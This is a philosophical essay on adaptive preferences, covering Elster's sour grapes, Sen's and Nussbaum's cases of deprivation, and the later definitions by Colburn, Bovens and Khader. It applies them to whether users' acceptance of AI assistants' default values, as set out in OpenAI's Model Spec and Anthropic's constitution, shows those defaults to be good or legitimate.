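# Adaptive preferences and the acceptance of AI defaults when alternatives are limited

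## What does it mean to accept an AI system's default values?

People sometimes come to want something less only because they cannot have it, and not because they have learned anything new about it. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Jon Elster calls the classic case "sour grapes", after the fox in the fable. The idea matters politically because governments, employers and firms often defend an arrangement by pointing out that the people who live under it are content. If those people are content only because they had no alternative, their contentment seems to be weaker evidence that the arrangement is good. Philosophers disagree about how much weaker, and some deny that it is weaker at all.

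AI assistants raise the same question. They come with settings on matters of value that companies have already chosen. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, counts its users in the hundreds of millions, and few of them had any part in choosing these settings. Most seem to accept them, in the sense that they keep using the product. Does their continued use show that the settings are good, or that the companies have the right to choose them? Does it show less if users had few alternatives? Few writers have applied the theory of adaptive preferences to AI directly.

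### What a default is, and who sets it

An AI default is how an AI system behaves on a question of value (what it refuses, favours or stays neutral on) unless someone changes the setting. Developers use the word more broadly. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, default behaviours are whatever Claude does without specific instructions, including the language it replies in.

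Every assistant needs defaults. If a user asks whether the rich should pay more tax without saying how she wants the question handled, the assistant has to respond somehow, even if only by refusing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's counterpart to the constitution, treats refusing to discuss a polarizing topic as itself an agenda, because silence favours the status quo. OpenAI writes defaults down mostly for practical reasons, since a model that had to work out such answers afresh each time would be less predictable.

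On the tax question, OpenAI's default is for the assistant to set out the benefits of higher taxes on the wealthy, then the objections, without taking a side. It wants the same for moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal. But the assistant should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong, so somebody has to decide which questions get a neutral answer. OpenAI concedes that the principle may be controversial, because the assistant will stay neutral on some things that some people find morally wrong. (OpenAI revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and again in August 2026. In its *Model Release Notes*, it announced changes on teenage users and false premises, among other things, but none to the neutrality rule, though it also made small edits that it did not itemise.) Anthropic asks Claude for "professional reticence" about its own opinions on hot-button issues such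 as abortion. Anthropic says this respects the user's independence, because people do not want a machine to patronise them or press them towards a view.

Refusals are the more familiar kind of default. In one example from the October 2025 Model Spec, a user asks for help writing erotica. The assistant should explain that OpenAI's policies prohibit sexually explicit content and offer to critique the draft or help with the rest of the story. Anthropic also keeps explicit content off by default, but lets others adjust this default.

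Tone also carries values, though it is easier to overlook. When a user asks whether she should break up with her boyfriend, OpenAI wants the answer to defer to her, reasoning that only she can decide, and it counts a frank "yes" as a violation. Claude softens criticism of a user's work unless the user asks for bluntness. These defaults also change. OpenAI made the default personality of one ChatGPT model more conversational in January 2026 and more measured in February, then released a successor with fewer caveats in March. Users can choose another style from a menu, but those who don't will get the current default.

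Several parties can set an AI system's defaults. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which nobody outside the company can change, come first, followed by system rules, which OpenAI can vary by product or by the user's age. Next come instructions from developers (the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models), then those from users, and last, guidelines that context alone can override. Neutrality on contested questions is a user-level default, so either a developer or a user can turn it off with an instruction. Anthropic distinguishes between itself, the "operators" who build on Claude, and users. It keeps a short list of hard constraints fixed for everyone and lets operators and users adjust much of the rest within its policies. An operator can turn off the default of treating controversial topics in a balanced way, for instance to run a debate-practice tool, and can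 also stop users from changing a setting.

The behavior a user sees may reflect a choice by the developer, by a business or institution in between, or by the user herself through inaction, and she may have no way of knowing which. OpenAI gives the example of a business that instructs the model to argue against affirmative action, and notes that the end user may not be aware of the instruction. This affects how much weight her acceptance should carry. A person's feasible set is the options she can take, or believes she can take, and a setting she has never heard of is outside it even if she could change it in ten seconds.

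A model's behaviour can also differ from its written defaults. In OpenAI's own evaluation, GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Users accept or reject the behaviour they encounter, and hardly any of them will have read the Model Spec.

### Using, approving, consenting, endorsing

Accepting an AI default here means using it, approving of it or not objecting to it, whatever the reason. This definition is deliberately broad because the figures people cite as evidence of acceptance, such as subscriptions, satisfaction scores and an absence of complaints, are just as broad. These forms of acceptance need not occur together, since a person can use a default without approving of it.

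Use is a behaviour. A clerk who opens the assistant her employer provides is using it, but this tells an observer almost nothing about what she thinks of its stance on euthanasia. Approval is a favourable attitude, which a survey can detect. Use and approval can each occur without the other. Consent is an act by which a person gives someone permission to do what they otherwise might not do, and it usually requires some knowledge of what is being permitted and some real ability to refuse. Clicking "agree" on terms of service looks like consent but often involves little of either. A user can also approve of a default that nobody asked her to consent to.

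Endorsement, which is narrower than all of these, is acceptance based on the person's own judgement that the default is good or right. Someone who likes a neutral assistant because it is restful, or because she has used nothing else, approves of it but does not endorse it. She would endorse it if she had considered how a machine that talks to millions of people should use its influence and concluded that it should not express opinions, though she might give the same survey answers in either case.

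Anthropic draws much the same distinction when it describes what it hopes for from Claude. It wants the model to engage with the values in the constitution "rather than simply accepting them", partly because values that others merely impose "seem likely to be brittle". It applies a related standard to users' reliance on Claude, which it considers acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection. For example, relying on Claude for a piece of code is unobjectionable if the person doesn't want to learn to write it. It is harder to find out what millions of users would endorse on reflection.

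People differ a good deal in what they say they want from AI when a survey lets them answer in their own words. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 answers from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. Each respondent described in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. Some respondents wanted guardrails, the limits on what a model will say or do, and others rejected them. Many also distinguished what a model should do by default from what it should do if somebody asks. The usual training method, in which raters pick the better of two responses, cannot record that distinction.

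These answers are weak evidence about any one person. They averaged 40 words, and a respondent who did not mention political neutrality may still like it. The coding also required judgement, and two human coders agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But these limitations are unlikely to account for the disagreement over guardrails. If people start out wanting opposite things and then use the same assistant with the same guardrails, some of them are accepting a default they did not want, though Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale do not draw this conclusion. The survey answers come from a single point in time, so they cannot show whether those people continue to mind.

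### The argument from acceptance

Legitimacy is the rightfulness of someone's power to decide. The word is also often used for people's belief that the power is rightful, but a survey can measure only that belief. A population may revere a ruler who took office by fraud, or resent a court that is acting within its proper authority. Anthropic asks Claude to judge attempts to gain or use power by whether the process was fair, whether the power is subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the actor works openly. The list does not include how many people approve. Anthropic had seizures of power in mind, so applying these questions to a company's power to set AI defaults extends their purpose, but doing so shows one way acceptance could matter. Anthropic counts building better products and forming voluntary alliances as fair ways to gain power, and they are presumably fair partly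 because people can turn them down.

A developer could therefore defend its defaults by arguing that very many people use the assistant, most are satisfied, and they could have gone elsewhere but did not, so the company has a fair claim to set the defaults as it does. This argument is a reconstruction, but parts of it appear in what developers publish. In early 2026 OpenAI cut the default time its model spent thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster responses, and it said that a change of tone directly reflected user feedback. In the Model Spec, OpenAI gives the businesses that build on its models broad latitude, trusting that any who restrict their users too much will be "less competitive in an open market". The remark is about those businesses, but the same reasoning extends easily to OpenAI itself. If people leave what they dislike, those who stay must like it, or at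 least not dislike it much.

The critic replies that people had little else to accept. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point to social media as a precedent. Platforms presented themselves as neutral intermediaries, and by the time it was clear that their ranking and moderation reflected value judgements, network effects had made them inescapable. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale think AI systems risk going the same way. OpenAI expects AI to become a foundational technology comparable to basic internet infrastructure, which people find hard to do without. The company also shares some of the critic's worry. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) rejects a future in which only a few control AI.

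The reply can mean two things, and they call for different evidence. It may mean that people put up with defaults they still dislike. In that case the developer has mistaken use for approval, and a decent survey would expose the mistake. Or it may mean that people now sincerely approve because they lacked alternatives. A survey would not expose that, since the respondents would be telling the truth. This second version depends on adaptive preferences, and it implies that people's acceptance should count for less, or nothing, as support for the legitimacy of whoever set the default. Whether the default itself is good is a separate question, since a neutral assistant might be exactly what a democracy needs even if no one's approval of it counted for anything.

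Whether the critic is right depends on how constrained people are, and three conditions are at issue:

- Concentration: a few companies supply most of the leading assistants, which limits the range of defaults on offer.
- Switching costs: a person who moves to another provider loses something in money, time, data, skill or attachment.
- Dependence: a person or organisation functions markedly worse without a particular AI system.

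### A teacher and a neutral assistant

In a hypothetical case, a politics teacher works at a school that licenses one AI assistant for staff and pupils. By default, the assistant gives no view of its own on contested political questions. If she asks about a wealth tax, it only lays out the arguments on each side. It will write a one-sided speech if she requests one, as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both generally allow. But when the school introduces the assistant, she wants one that takes its own position and argues for it, so that her pupils have a view to argue against. The school can change this default but has not done so.

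A year later a colleague asks her about it, and she says she prefers the neutral assistant and would not now choose the kind that argues, even if the school offered it. Suppose she is sincere and the default has not changed.

By any ordinary measure, the developer could correctly count her as a satisfied user, because she uses the assistant, approves of it, and has no complaint. But her answer to the colleague does not settle whether she endorses the default. She may have learned something during the year about what a neutral assistant does for a class, or she may have stopped wanting what the school was never going to give her. Other explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

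## What did Elster mean by sour grapes?

In La Fontaine's version of the fable, a half-starved fox sees ripe red grapes at the top of a trellis. He wants them but cannot reach them, so he says they are too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine asks whether this was not better than complaining. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster was less interested in whether the fox feels better than in what other people can conclude from his change of mind. The same question arises with the teacher who says she now prefers a neutral assistant.

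In *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, Elster (1982) raised the problem for utilitarians, who judge an arrangement by how much welfare it produces and often measure welfare by how far people get what they want. A year later he published a slightly different version as a chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). In both he asks why satisfying people's wants should decide what is just when the wants themselves may come from "a process that preempts the choice".

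Suppose a utilitarian has to decide whether to keep the fox away from the grapes. The fox thinks the grapes are sour, so the utilitarian concludes that keeping him away does him no harm. But the fox thinks them sour only because he is convinced he will never get them. His exclusion produced the preference before anyone consulted him, and the utilitarian then uses that preference to justify the exclusion. Elster thinks every form of utilitarianism has this problem, whether it adds welfare up or averages it, and whether it judges single acts or general rules. This is presumably because they all start from people's wants and ignore where those wants came from.

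In his preface to the 2016 edition, the philosopher Richard Holton separates two objections to utilitarianism. The first is that utilitarians may get no guidance at all, because if people adapt completely to whatever they are given, every arrangement satisfies them equally and there is no basis for choosing one over another. This objection has full force only if adaptation is complete or nearly so. The second is a moral intuition that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however good he is at living without them. It applies even to a single fox, but a committed utilitarian may not share the intuition.

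Elster was not writing about AI, but the first objection is a problem for a developer who points to satisfied users. If users would come to like either a neutral or an opinionated assistant after a year with it, satisfaction would be high whichever one the developer chose, so it can't be a reason for choosing one over the other. If users adapted only partly, their satisfaction would still be some evidence for the choice, but weaker than if they had not adapted at all.

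### The change in preference

The idea fits in a simple notation. Write x ≻ y for "this person ranks x above y". Her preference for y is adaptive if three things hold:

1. While x is in her feasible set (the options open to her), x ≻ y.
2. After x has left the set, y ≻ x.
3. The removal of x explains the change, and new evidence does not.

For the fox, x is eating the grapes and y is going without. The first two conditions hold for anyone who changes her mind after losing an option, for whatever reason, so the third is needed to distinguish sour grapes from other changes of mind. It is also the hardest to observe. A fox who says he would love the grapes but will look for berries instead does not meet even the second condition. He is making do, because he still ranks x above y and takes y because it is what he can get.

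Holton notes that the fable is a slightly inaccurate illustration because the fox ends up with a false belief. The grapes are not sour, and a passer-by could prove it by handing him one. If he had instead stopped wanting them, or come to want not to eat them, he would have made no mistake that anyone could correct. Similarly, the teacher may now believe that an assistant that argues would confuse her pupils, which a trial in class could test, or she may simply have stopped wanting one, which involves no belief to disprove.

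The fox is not inconsistent either. Elster distinguishes a thin theory of rationality, which requires only that a person's beliefs and preferences be consistent with one another, from a broad theory, which also covers whether the beliefs and desires are themselves reasonable. On the thin theory, the fox is rational both before and after he looks up at the trellis. To say what is wrong with him, Elster has to look at how his desire came about, which he does largely by comparing it with other ways in which wants and possibilities come to match, or fail to.

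### Five things that are not sour grapes

Learning can produce the same reversal. A fox who climbs the trellis, tastes a grape and spits it out also ends with y ≻ x, but he changed his mind because of the taste. In practice, it can be hard to tell learning from habit. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, a close reading of Elster's work, gives the example of a farmer who once worked in the city and goes back to the countryside out of nostalgia. He has tried both lives, so his preference may be informed. Or the countryside may have become a habit he can no longer break, in which case he is closer to an addict.

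In character planning, a person deliberately shapes her wants to fit what is possible. Elster's models are the Stoics and the Buddhists. A Stoic who gives up wanting high office has a preference about her own preferences (a meta-preference) and changes her desires to fit it. The fox has only a drive that he is unaware of. The epigraph to Elster's chapter in the 1983 book is a remark by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, who says that the fox's verdict would be good Buddhism if he had reached it by seeing through the illusion of desire rather than through an illusion about the grapes.

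Elster thinks character planning can be perfectly rational, but he came to doubt how much of it people can do. In his preface he admits that he was too enthusiastic in his earlier book, *Ulysses and the Sirens*, about people's power to choose their own character. Some states come about only as by-products of doing something else. An insomniac who tries to fall asleep makes things worse, and nobody can become spontaneous by trying. Some wants may be like this too, so a person who tries to stop minding something may well fail.

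In precommitment, a person changes his feasible set to suit his present preferences, whereas the fox's preferences change to suit his feasible set. Ulysses, for example, has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows what he will want when he hears the sirens. Precommitment and sour grapes can occur together. Someone who marries gives up certain options on purpose and may later stop wanting them without trying to. A soldier who asks for a posting to the front is, in Mongin's summary, like Ulysses and the fox at once, and if he also hopes that combat will make him braver, he is planning his character as well.

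In manipulation, another person shapes someone's desires. A cinema that flashes images of ice cream between the frames of a film, too fast for the audience to notice, gives people a desire that serves the cinema. The fox's desire changes without anyone else causing it, and the owner of the vineyard may not even know that he exists. This difference matters whenever somebody powerful gains from other people's contentment, because the gain alone does not show that they arranged it. Elster argues that in social science generally, an effect's benefit to an institution does not explain the effect unless someone can show the mechanism that connects them. By the same standard, an AI company's profit from users who have stopped minding a default is not evidence that the company set out to make them stop.

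Finally, sour grapes differ from what Elster calls counteradaptive preferences, in which people want something because it is out of reach. His examples are the proverb about greener grass on the other side of the fence and a man who wants to be in Paris whenever he is in London, and in London whenever he is in Paris. Mongin rightly objects that the man's case is different. He can always take the next boat, so his feasible set is the same in both cities. His preference varies with where he is, rather than with what he can get, as the fox's does.

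The objection is relevant to AI because a user's preference can also change with her situation while her options stay the same. A person may like whichever assistant she is using, and like another just as much after switching to it. This preference would come from familiarity, and it could arise even in a market with fifty suppliers and no barriers to switching. It might be a reason to doubt her judgement, but a lack of alternatives would not explain it.

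### Reversing and overshooting

Two further features interested Elster because they might have effects that others could observe. One is whether a change of preference reverses. Changes that come from learning generally do not, since a person who gets an option back still knows what she found out about it. A fox who only talked himself out of the grapes may want them again as soon as somebody lowers the trellis. Reversibility is only a partial test, however, because habits are also hard to reverse. A preference that changes back probably did not come from learning, but one that lasts could have come from either learning or habit.

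The other feature is overshooting. Elster suggests that sour grapes tends to change preferences more than the situation requires, whereas a person who plans her character can aim for wants that exactly match what is possible for her. In the notation, the fox would stop being frustrated as soon as he was indifferent between x and y, so he overshoots if he goes on to despise the grapes. Elster adds that sour grapes usually works by downgrading what a person cannot have, and character planning by upgrading what she can have.

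Mongin finds the remark about downgrading and upgrading accurate but hard to express in the economist's terms, and a small example shows why. Let the fox value the grapes at 10 and going without at 6. If he downgrades the grapes to 2, going without leads by 4. If he leaves the grapes at 10 and upgrades going without to 14, it also leads by 4. Utility numbers of the ordinary kind have no fixed zero, so one can add 8 to both values in the first case and obtain the second. Nothing in his choices between the two would reveal which had happened. (A third option might help, if an observer could be sure that the fox's opinion of it had not moved.)

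Elster also offers overshooting as a conjecture and does not test it. A test would require some people who adapted without planning and others who planned without adapting, but real people often do both. The soldier at the front is therefore not evidence either way, even if he becomes excessively indifferent to danger.

### Autonomy as a residual

Elster's objection to the fox is ultimately about autonomy. He describes autonomy as being for desires what judgement is for belief, meaning roughly that a desire should form in the right way, just as a belief should come from weighing the evidence. This lets him argue that people can become more frustrated yet better off in one important respect, which a utilitarian cannot easily say.

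Elster's example is the Industrial Revolution. Once people could picture a fairer industrial society that nobody had built, they thought less of the one they had. A utilitarian who compares how satisfied people were with life before industry and with industrial society afterwards would count the new discontent as a loss. Elster saw the change in what people wanted as a step forward for autonomy.

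Mongin points out that the example does not fit Elster's own criteria. Under one criterion, a person is presumably autonomous if she ranks highest something she cannot have, since she has evidently not adjusted her wants to her options. Under another, which Elster proposes only tentatively, her ranking of x and y should not reverse. The discontented industrial population meets the first criterion but not the second. Mongin also doubts that people can always rank a possibility they have never encountered. A consumer can judge a basket of goods she cannot afford, but a villager before the Industrial Revolution may not have been able to compare x, y and z. The same doubt applies to surveys that ask AI users whether they would prefer a kind of assistant that no company has yet built.

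Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, makes a more basic criticism. Elster considers several definitions of autonomy, rejects them all, and settles for treating it as a "mere residual", or what remains after removing the desires that came from sour grapes and other suspect mechanisms. But then he cannot explain why those mechanisms are suspect. If sour grapes is bad because it undermines autonomy, and autonomy is just what remains without sour grapes and the other mechanisms, the explanation is circular.

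Elster's distinction between sour grapes and character planning is weak for the same reason. A Stoic and the fox both change their wants because of what they cannot have, but Elster approves only of the Stoic, so he needs a clear way to tell them apart. Colburn finds three criteria in the book and argues that they classify cases differently.

Calling sour grapes a purely causal process doesn't distinguish it from character planning, in which people consciously shape their own preferences, because planners' choices presumably have causes too. Whether the change is conscious seems a better test, but people form few of their preferences consciously. They don't decide to become hungry before dinner, for example, and only a very strict idea of autonomy would find fault with wanting to eat.

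Colburn spends longest on the third line, between drives and meta-preferences. It resembles the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's influential account of autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them in the light of higher-order ones. Colburn challenges it with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman who has grown up believing that a wife should obey does not want to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have disobedient wants. The second desire leads her to suppress the first without noticing. By the third line this counts as character planning, because a higher-order preference did the shaping. Yet she may have acquired that preference because her society offered so little to an independent-minded woman, in which case it is itself sour grapes. (Cases of deprivation like this one later became the centre of the debate.) There are also opposite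 cases, in which an appetite drives someone who knows exactly what she is doing. For example, a person who is always hungry may deliberately cultivate a taste for cheap food so that she can eat more of it.

### Colburn's repair

To replace the residual, Colburn starts by defining autonomy positively, as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. Deciding for oneself has two conditions.

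The first is endorsement, which means that the person would judge the thing to be valuable if she reflected on what to pursue in life. She doesn't need to have actually reflected. Colburn imagines a woman gifted at both genetics and piano who goes into cancer research without ever weighing the two careers. Her choice still counts as endorsed because she knew the alternatives and could have explained her decision if asked.

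The second is independence. Her reflection has to be free of influences that would mean she is not deciding for herself. Colburn does not list them all, but he proposes that one kind, which he calls covert influence, always rules out independence. An influence is covert if it can explain what she wants only as long as she is unaware of it.

In the cinema example, a woman comes out at the interval wanting ice cream. If asked why, she says how good it tastes, but the true explanation is the hidden images. If the manager tells her about them, she may still want the ice cream, but the explanation has to change. Either she finds that she has other reasons for wanting it, or she disowns the desire and feels it as an unwelcome craving. A hidden cause is not enough to make an influence covert. Few people know the physiology of hunger, but they could learn it while eating and continue for the same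 reason as before.

The fox fails the test because he explains his preference by saying that the grapes are sour, and he could not keep saying this if he realised that he believes it only because he can't reach them. The Stoic passes because she has always known what she is doing and why. On Colburn's account, sour grapes is always covert and character planning never is, and this difference is why only sour grapes is bad.

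Colburn's "endorsement" is weaker than endorsement in the earlier sense, which requires the judgement to be the person's own. A user could meet his first condition but fail his second if she would sincerely call the neutral default valuable only because of something she could not acknowledge. She would have to meet both conditions to endorse the default in the earlier sense.

Colburn's account has weaknesses, some of which he acknowledges. It will not persuade anyone who understands autonomy differently or thinks it unimportant, and he gives only indirect arguments for his own conception. Character planning is also not always benign. The philosopher David Zimmerman worries about people with hardly any options who consciously try to extinguish every desire that makes them unhappy. Nothing about this is covert, yet it looks much more troubling than Stoicism. Colburn answers that planning does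 not always support autonomy, but can when the person would endorse the ideal that guides it.

His two categories also seem to leave out a common case. The teacher might say that she stopped wanting an assistant that argues because the school was never going to provide one, and that she no longer thinks about it. She didn't plan this change, so it isn't character planning, but she knows why it happened, so the explanation isn't covert either. In the three-part notation, her preference is still adaptive. Colburn could reply that if the preference survives her knowing where it came from, something else must now be sustaining it, as with the customer who finds other reasons to want ice cream. That may be so, but a want can also fade while the person is aware of it fading. If such cases are frequent, covertness applies to only some of the people whose preferences changed because they lost an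 option.

### Bovens's alternative

In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Luc Bovens (1992) argues that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences, while sour grapes does not. As Colburn reports it, the proposal depends on the difference between a type of thing and a token, or single instance, of it. The fox lowers his opinion of one bunch of grapes, but he still likes ripe, sweet fruit, and these grapes are ripe and sweet, so his reasons no longer support his ranking. Someone who plans her character typically revises her reasons too. If she has trained herself to care less about sweetness in general, she can rank the grapes low without contradiction.

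This proposal is attractive because it identifies something an interviewer could ask about. If the teacher still believes that pupils learn best when they have a position to attack, and still looks for textbooks that take one, then her preference for a neutral assistant seems inconsistent with her other views. Colburn nevertheless sets the proposal aside, following Zimmerman, who objects that Bovens is wrong to focus on the content of a person's preferences and therefore overlooks important variants of sour grapes. One can imagine a fox who, after years without fruit, loses his taste for sweet things altogether without ever intending to. His low opinion of the grapes then fits his other likes and dislikes, and his preferences are as coherent as any Stoic's. A person's reasons can adapt as well as their preference rankings, and they have had the most time to do so in people who have gone without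 for longest.

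## What did Sen, Nussbaum and their successors add?

Elster's example is a fox that can't reach one bunch of grapes. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about people who had lacked enough food, schooling or safety since childhood, and who may never have had the chance to want anything else. The stakes are higher for these people, and their adaptation is harder to detect because an observer has no earlier preferences to compare with their current ones.

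### Contentment in hard conditions

Sen's *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987) examines how families in poor countries divide food, medical care and work between men and women. The division can decide who survives. At the time, Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men, while developing countries as a whole had 97. Sen calculated that if India's sex ratio had matched the African average, it would have had about 30 million more women for the same number of men. These figures don't depend on women's own accounts of their lives.

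Researchers had often observed that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her personal welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer by describing how her family was doing. Some concluded that the idea of personal welfare did not apply in such societies. Sen disagreed, partly because women's perceptions varied and could change quickly with politics or paid work outside the home. He also thought that when a woman sees no interests of her own apart from her family's, that attitude keeps an unequal division going. Deprived people may come to regard an unequal order as legitimate and so help to sustain it, which is why a lack of protest is not evidence that there is no inequality.

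Sen thinks someone with little hope of change has a reason for "cutting desires to shape" and taking pleasure in small mercies, because this protects her from disappointment. But a measure based on happiness or satisfied desire will understate how badly off she is. Sen prefers to ask about her functionings and capabilities, meaning what she is able to do or be, such as being well nourished, reading and writing, avoiding preventable illness and taking part in the life of her community. Undernourishment is bad for her whether or not she describes it that way.

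Her opinions still matter in Sen's account. They help explain which arrangements survive, and they may express aims other than her own well-being. A mother who gives her children the best food may be achieving what she wants. Sen would call this a success for her agency, but it doesn't show that she is well fed.

### The evidence from health surveys

The best-known evidence comes from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health ran in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine (Lal and Seal, 1949, *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*). Karavolas (2017), in *Adaptive Preference Formation & Autonomy*, gives the figures as Sen reported them. In the survey, 45.5% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", while 2.5% of widows said they were ill and none chose "indifferent". Yet widows were traditionally among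 the worst-off people in society and lacked basic nutrition, so Sen did not believe they were healthier than the men.

The contrast has more than one possible explanation. A widow might have stopped noticing that she was ill, or she might have known and seen no point in telling a visiting official.

Sen later made a similar argument about whole states. In *Health* (2002), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, he compared Kerala, which had the highest literacy and longevity in India, with Bihar, where people died younger and schools and medical services were poor. Kerala had by far the highest rate of reported illness in India, and states like Bihar had the lowest. Americans reported even higher rates of the same illnesses than Keralans did. Anyone who relied on these reports would conclude that people are healthiest where they die youngest. Keralans have continued to report more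 illness than Indians as a whole. According to *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants*, they reported 112 illnesses per 1,000 people in 1995, against 56 nationally, and 294 against 79 in 2018.

A healthier state can report more illness than a sicker one if its people are more likely to recognise and report their illnesses. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 people in one state are ill, and a fifth of them recognise and report it. A survey will record 60 ill people per 1,000. If 200 per 1,000 are ill in another state and four fifths of them report it, the survey will record 160. Sen noted that regular medical care can both reduce illness and make people more aware of the illness that remains.

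*Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?* (Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2009) found that Indians with less education reported more illness, the opposite of what one might expect if deprivation dulls people's awareness of it. In national surveys from the 1990s and 2004, people with no formal education had about 1.5 times the odds of reporting an illness. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) used a 2014 survey and also found that people of lower social and economic status reported more illness. But it describes an earlier study of Kerala by Dilip, in which the highest-spending group was 41% more likely to report illness than the lowest.

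These findings count against a simple version of Sen's claim, that the poorer of any two people will report less illness, but they count less against his comparison between states. A poor family in Bihar and its richer neighbour may have similar ideas of what counts as illness, so p may be much the same for both while T is higher for the poor family. p could differ a great deal between Bihar and Kerala. But some of Kerala's extra reported illness is probably real, because Keralans live longer and old people are ill more often. In Dilip's study, the odds of illness were more than four times as high for people over 60 as for younger adults.

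A better approach is to test the same people whose reports are in question. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, did this for hypertension and lung disease and found that self-reports substantially understated both. This supports Sen's doubts about self-reports but provides little evidence about adaptation, because high blood pressure often has no symptoms and a person can miss it without having adapted to anything.

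Karavolas raises a similar objection to the Singur case. She argues that the widows were wrong about how healthy they were and did not prefer illness to health. This seems right as far as adaptive preferences are concerned, because people who say in a survey whether they are ill are not ranking options. Sen's evidence shows that people's reports can be a poor guide to their condition. That is a problem for a utilitarian who relies on those reports, but it does not show that what people want has changed.

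### People who never had the lost preference

Nussbaum (2001) deals with wants more directly. *Adaptive preferences and women's options* draws on the lives of poor women in India. Vasanti stayed with a husband who beat her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. Jayamma did heavier work than the men at a brick kiln, for less pay and with no chance of promotion, and accepted this as how things were. A group of village women did not protest about their lack of clean water and electricity until a government programme encouraged them to.

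Philosophers usually call these adaptive preferences too, though Elster used the term more narrowly. Jayamma had never had equal pay, so she had no earlier ranking to reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes a shift from Elster's unconscious process to preferences that come from "life-long habituation".

Without the earlier ranking, Nussbaum needs some other way to say what has gone wrong. She can't object to adaptation as such, because much of it is harmless. A child who wants to fly like a bird gives up the wish in time and is probably better off for it. Giving up the wish for an education is different, and Nussbaum thinks that explaining the difference requires a view about which things are important in any human life. Her answer is a list of ten central capabilities:

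- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, which includes forming one's own idea of a good life and reflecting critically on it
- affiliation with other people
- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's environment, which includes taking part in politics

A government that follows the list should make sure people can do these things, but not require them to. Someone who can vote but stays at home still has the capability. Nussbaum says this avoids some of the paternalism in telling people what is good for them, though she concedes that choice, as she understands it, is a demanding ideal that many people do not live by.

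The list also explains why she rejects the view that policy should simply satisfy people's existing preferences. Many men have preferred to keep women out of schools and politics, and many women have not wanted to enter either. A government that only added up these preferences would preserve the arrangement that helped form them.

Some utilitarians try to avoid this by counting only informed desires, the ones a person would have if she knew the facts and reasoned clearly. Nussbaum doubts that this is enough. More information about wages might not have changed Jayamma's mind, because she seems to have lacked the belief that she was owed the same as the men. A theorist can stipulate that a well-informed person would have this belief, but that relies on an idea of equal worth that does not come from her desires.

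The village women are a harder case for Nussbaum. Once the programme arrived, they became much more discontented and asked the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. A defender of informed desires can say that they would always have preferred clean water and only needed to learn that they could get it. Nussbaum replies that the programme depended on an idea of good human functioning from the start. Presumably its organisers could not otherwise have counted the rise in discontent as progress. Both readings fit what happened. To decide between them, someone would have had to ask the women beforehand whether they would take clean water if offered it.

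Vasanti's case is doubtful for another reason. She called the abuse painful and bad, so she had probably not come to prefer it. She may have stayed in the marriage because leaving looked worse. Karavolas also doubts that she fits the definition. The cases that have most persuaded people that adaptation is a serious problem therefore seem to involve ignorance and bad options as well as changed preferences.

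### Three later definitions

Several later philosophers tried to say more exactly what makes an adaptive preference suspect.

Serene Khader's definition, from her work on development in the early 2010s, still uses a standard of the good, but a minimal one. A preference is adaptive in her sense if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, if she formed it in conditions that do not support flourishing, and if one would expect it to change in better conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "weak perfectionist" account. Perfectionists hold that some ways of living are better than others, whatever people want. The encyclopedia also notes that on Khader's view a person can hold an adaptive preference and still be autonomous, whereas Elster thought sour grapes undermined autonomy.

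Khader is also wary of diagnosing adaptation too quickly. In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) she discusses the philosopher Uma Narayan's case of women in India who veil. Some of them depend on income from a shrine, and the shrine's appeal depends on their visible purity. They would be poorer if the shrine closed, so their support for veiling may rest on a correct judgement about what they would lose if the practice changed, though an outsider might think they had simply absorbed the rule that women should veil. Khader thinks judgements like the women's are common, and that people who don't share their position will often miss them.

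*The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo 2014) discusses Nussbaum's reliance on a standard of the good. In Rosa Terlazzo's later account, whether an adaptive preference is faulty depends on how valuable the person's options were when they formed it. This avoids judging the preference directly, although someone still has to judge which options are valuable.

Jessica Begon (2015) separates two things that people may mean when they call a preference adaptive. They may mean that it is irrational, or a bad guide to what would be good for the person who has it, or they may mean that it is a bad guide to what she is entitled to as a matter of justice. The second claim does not require doubting her rationality. A woman who is content without the vote may understand her own interests perfectly well, but her contentment does not show that the state may deny her the vote.

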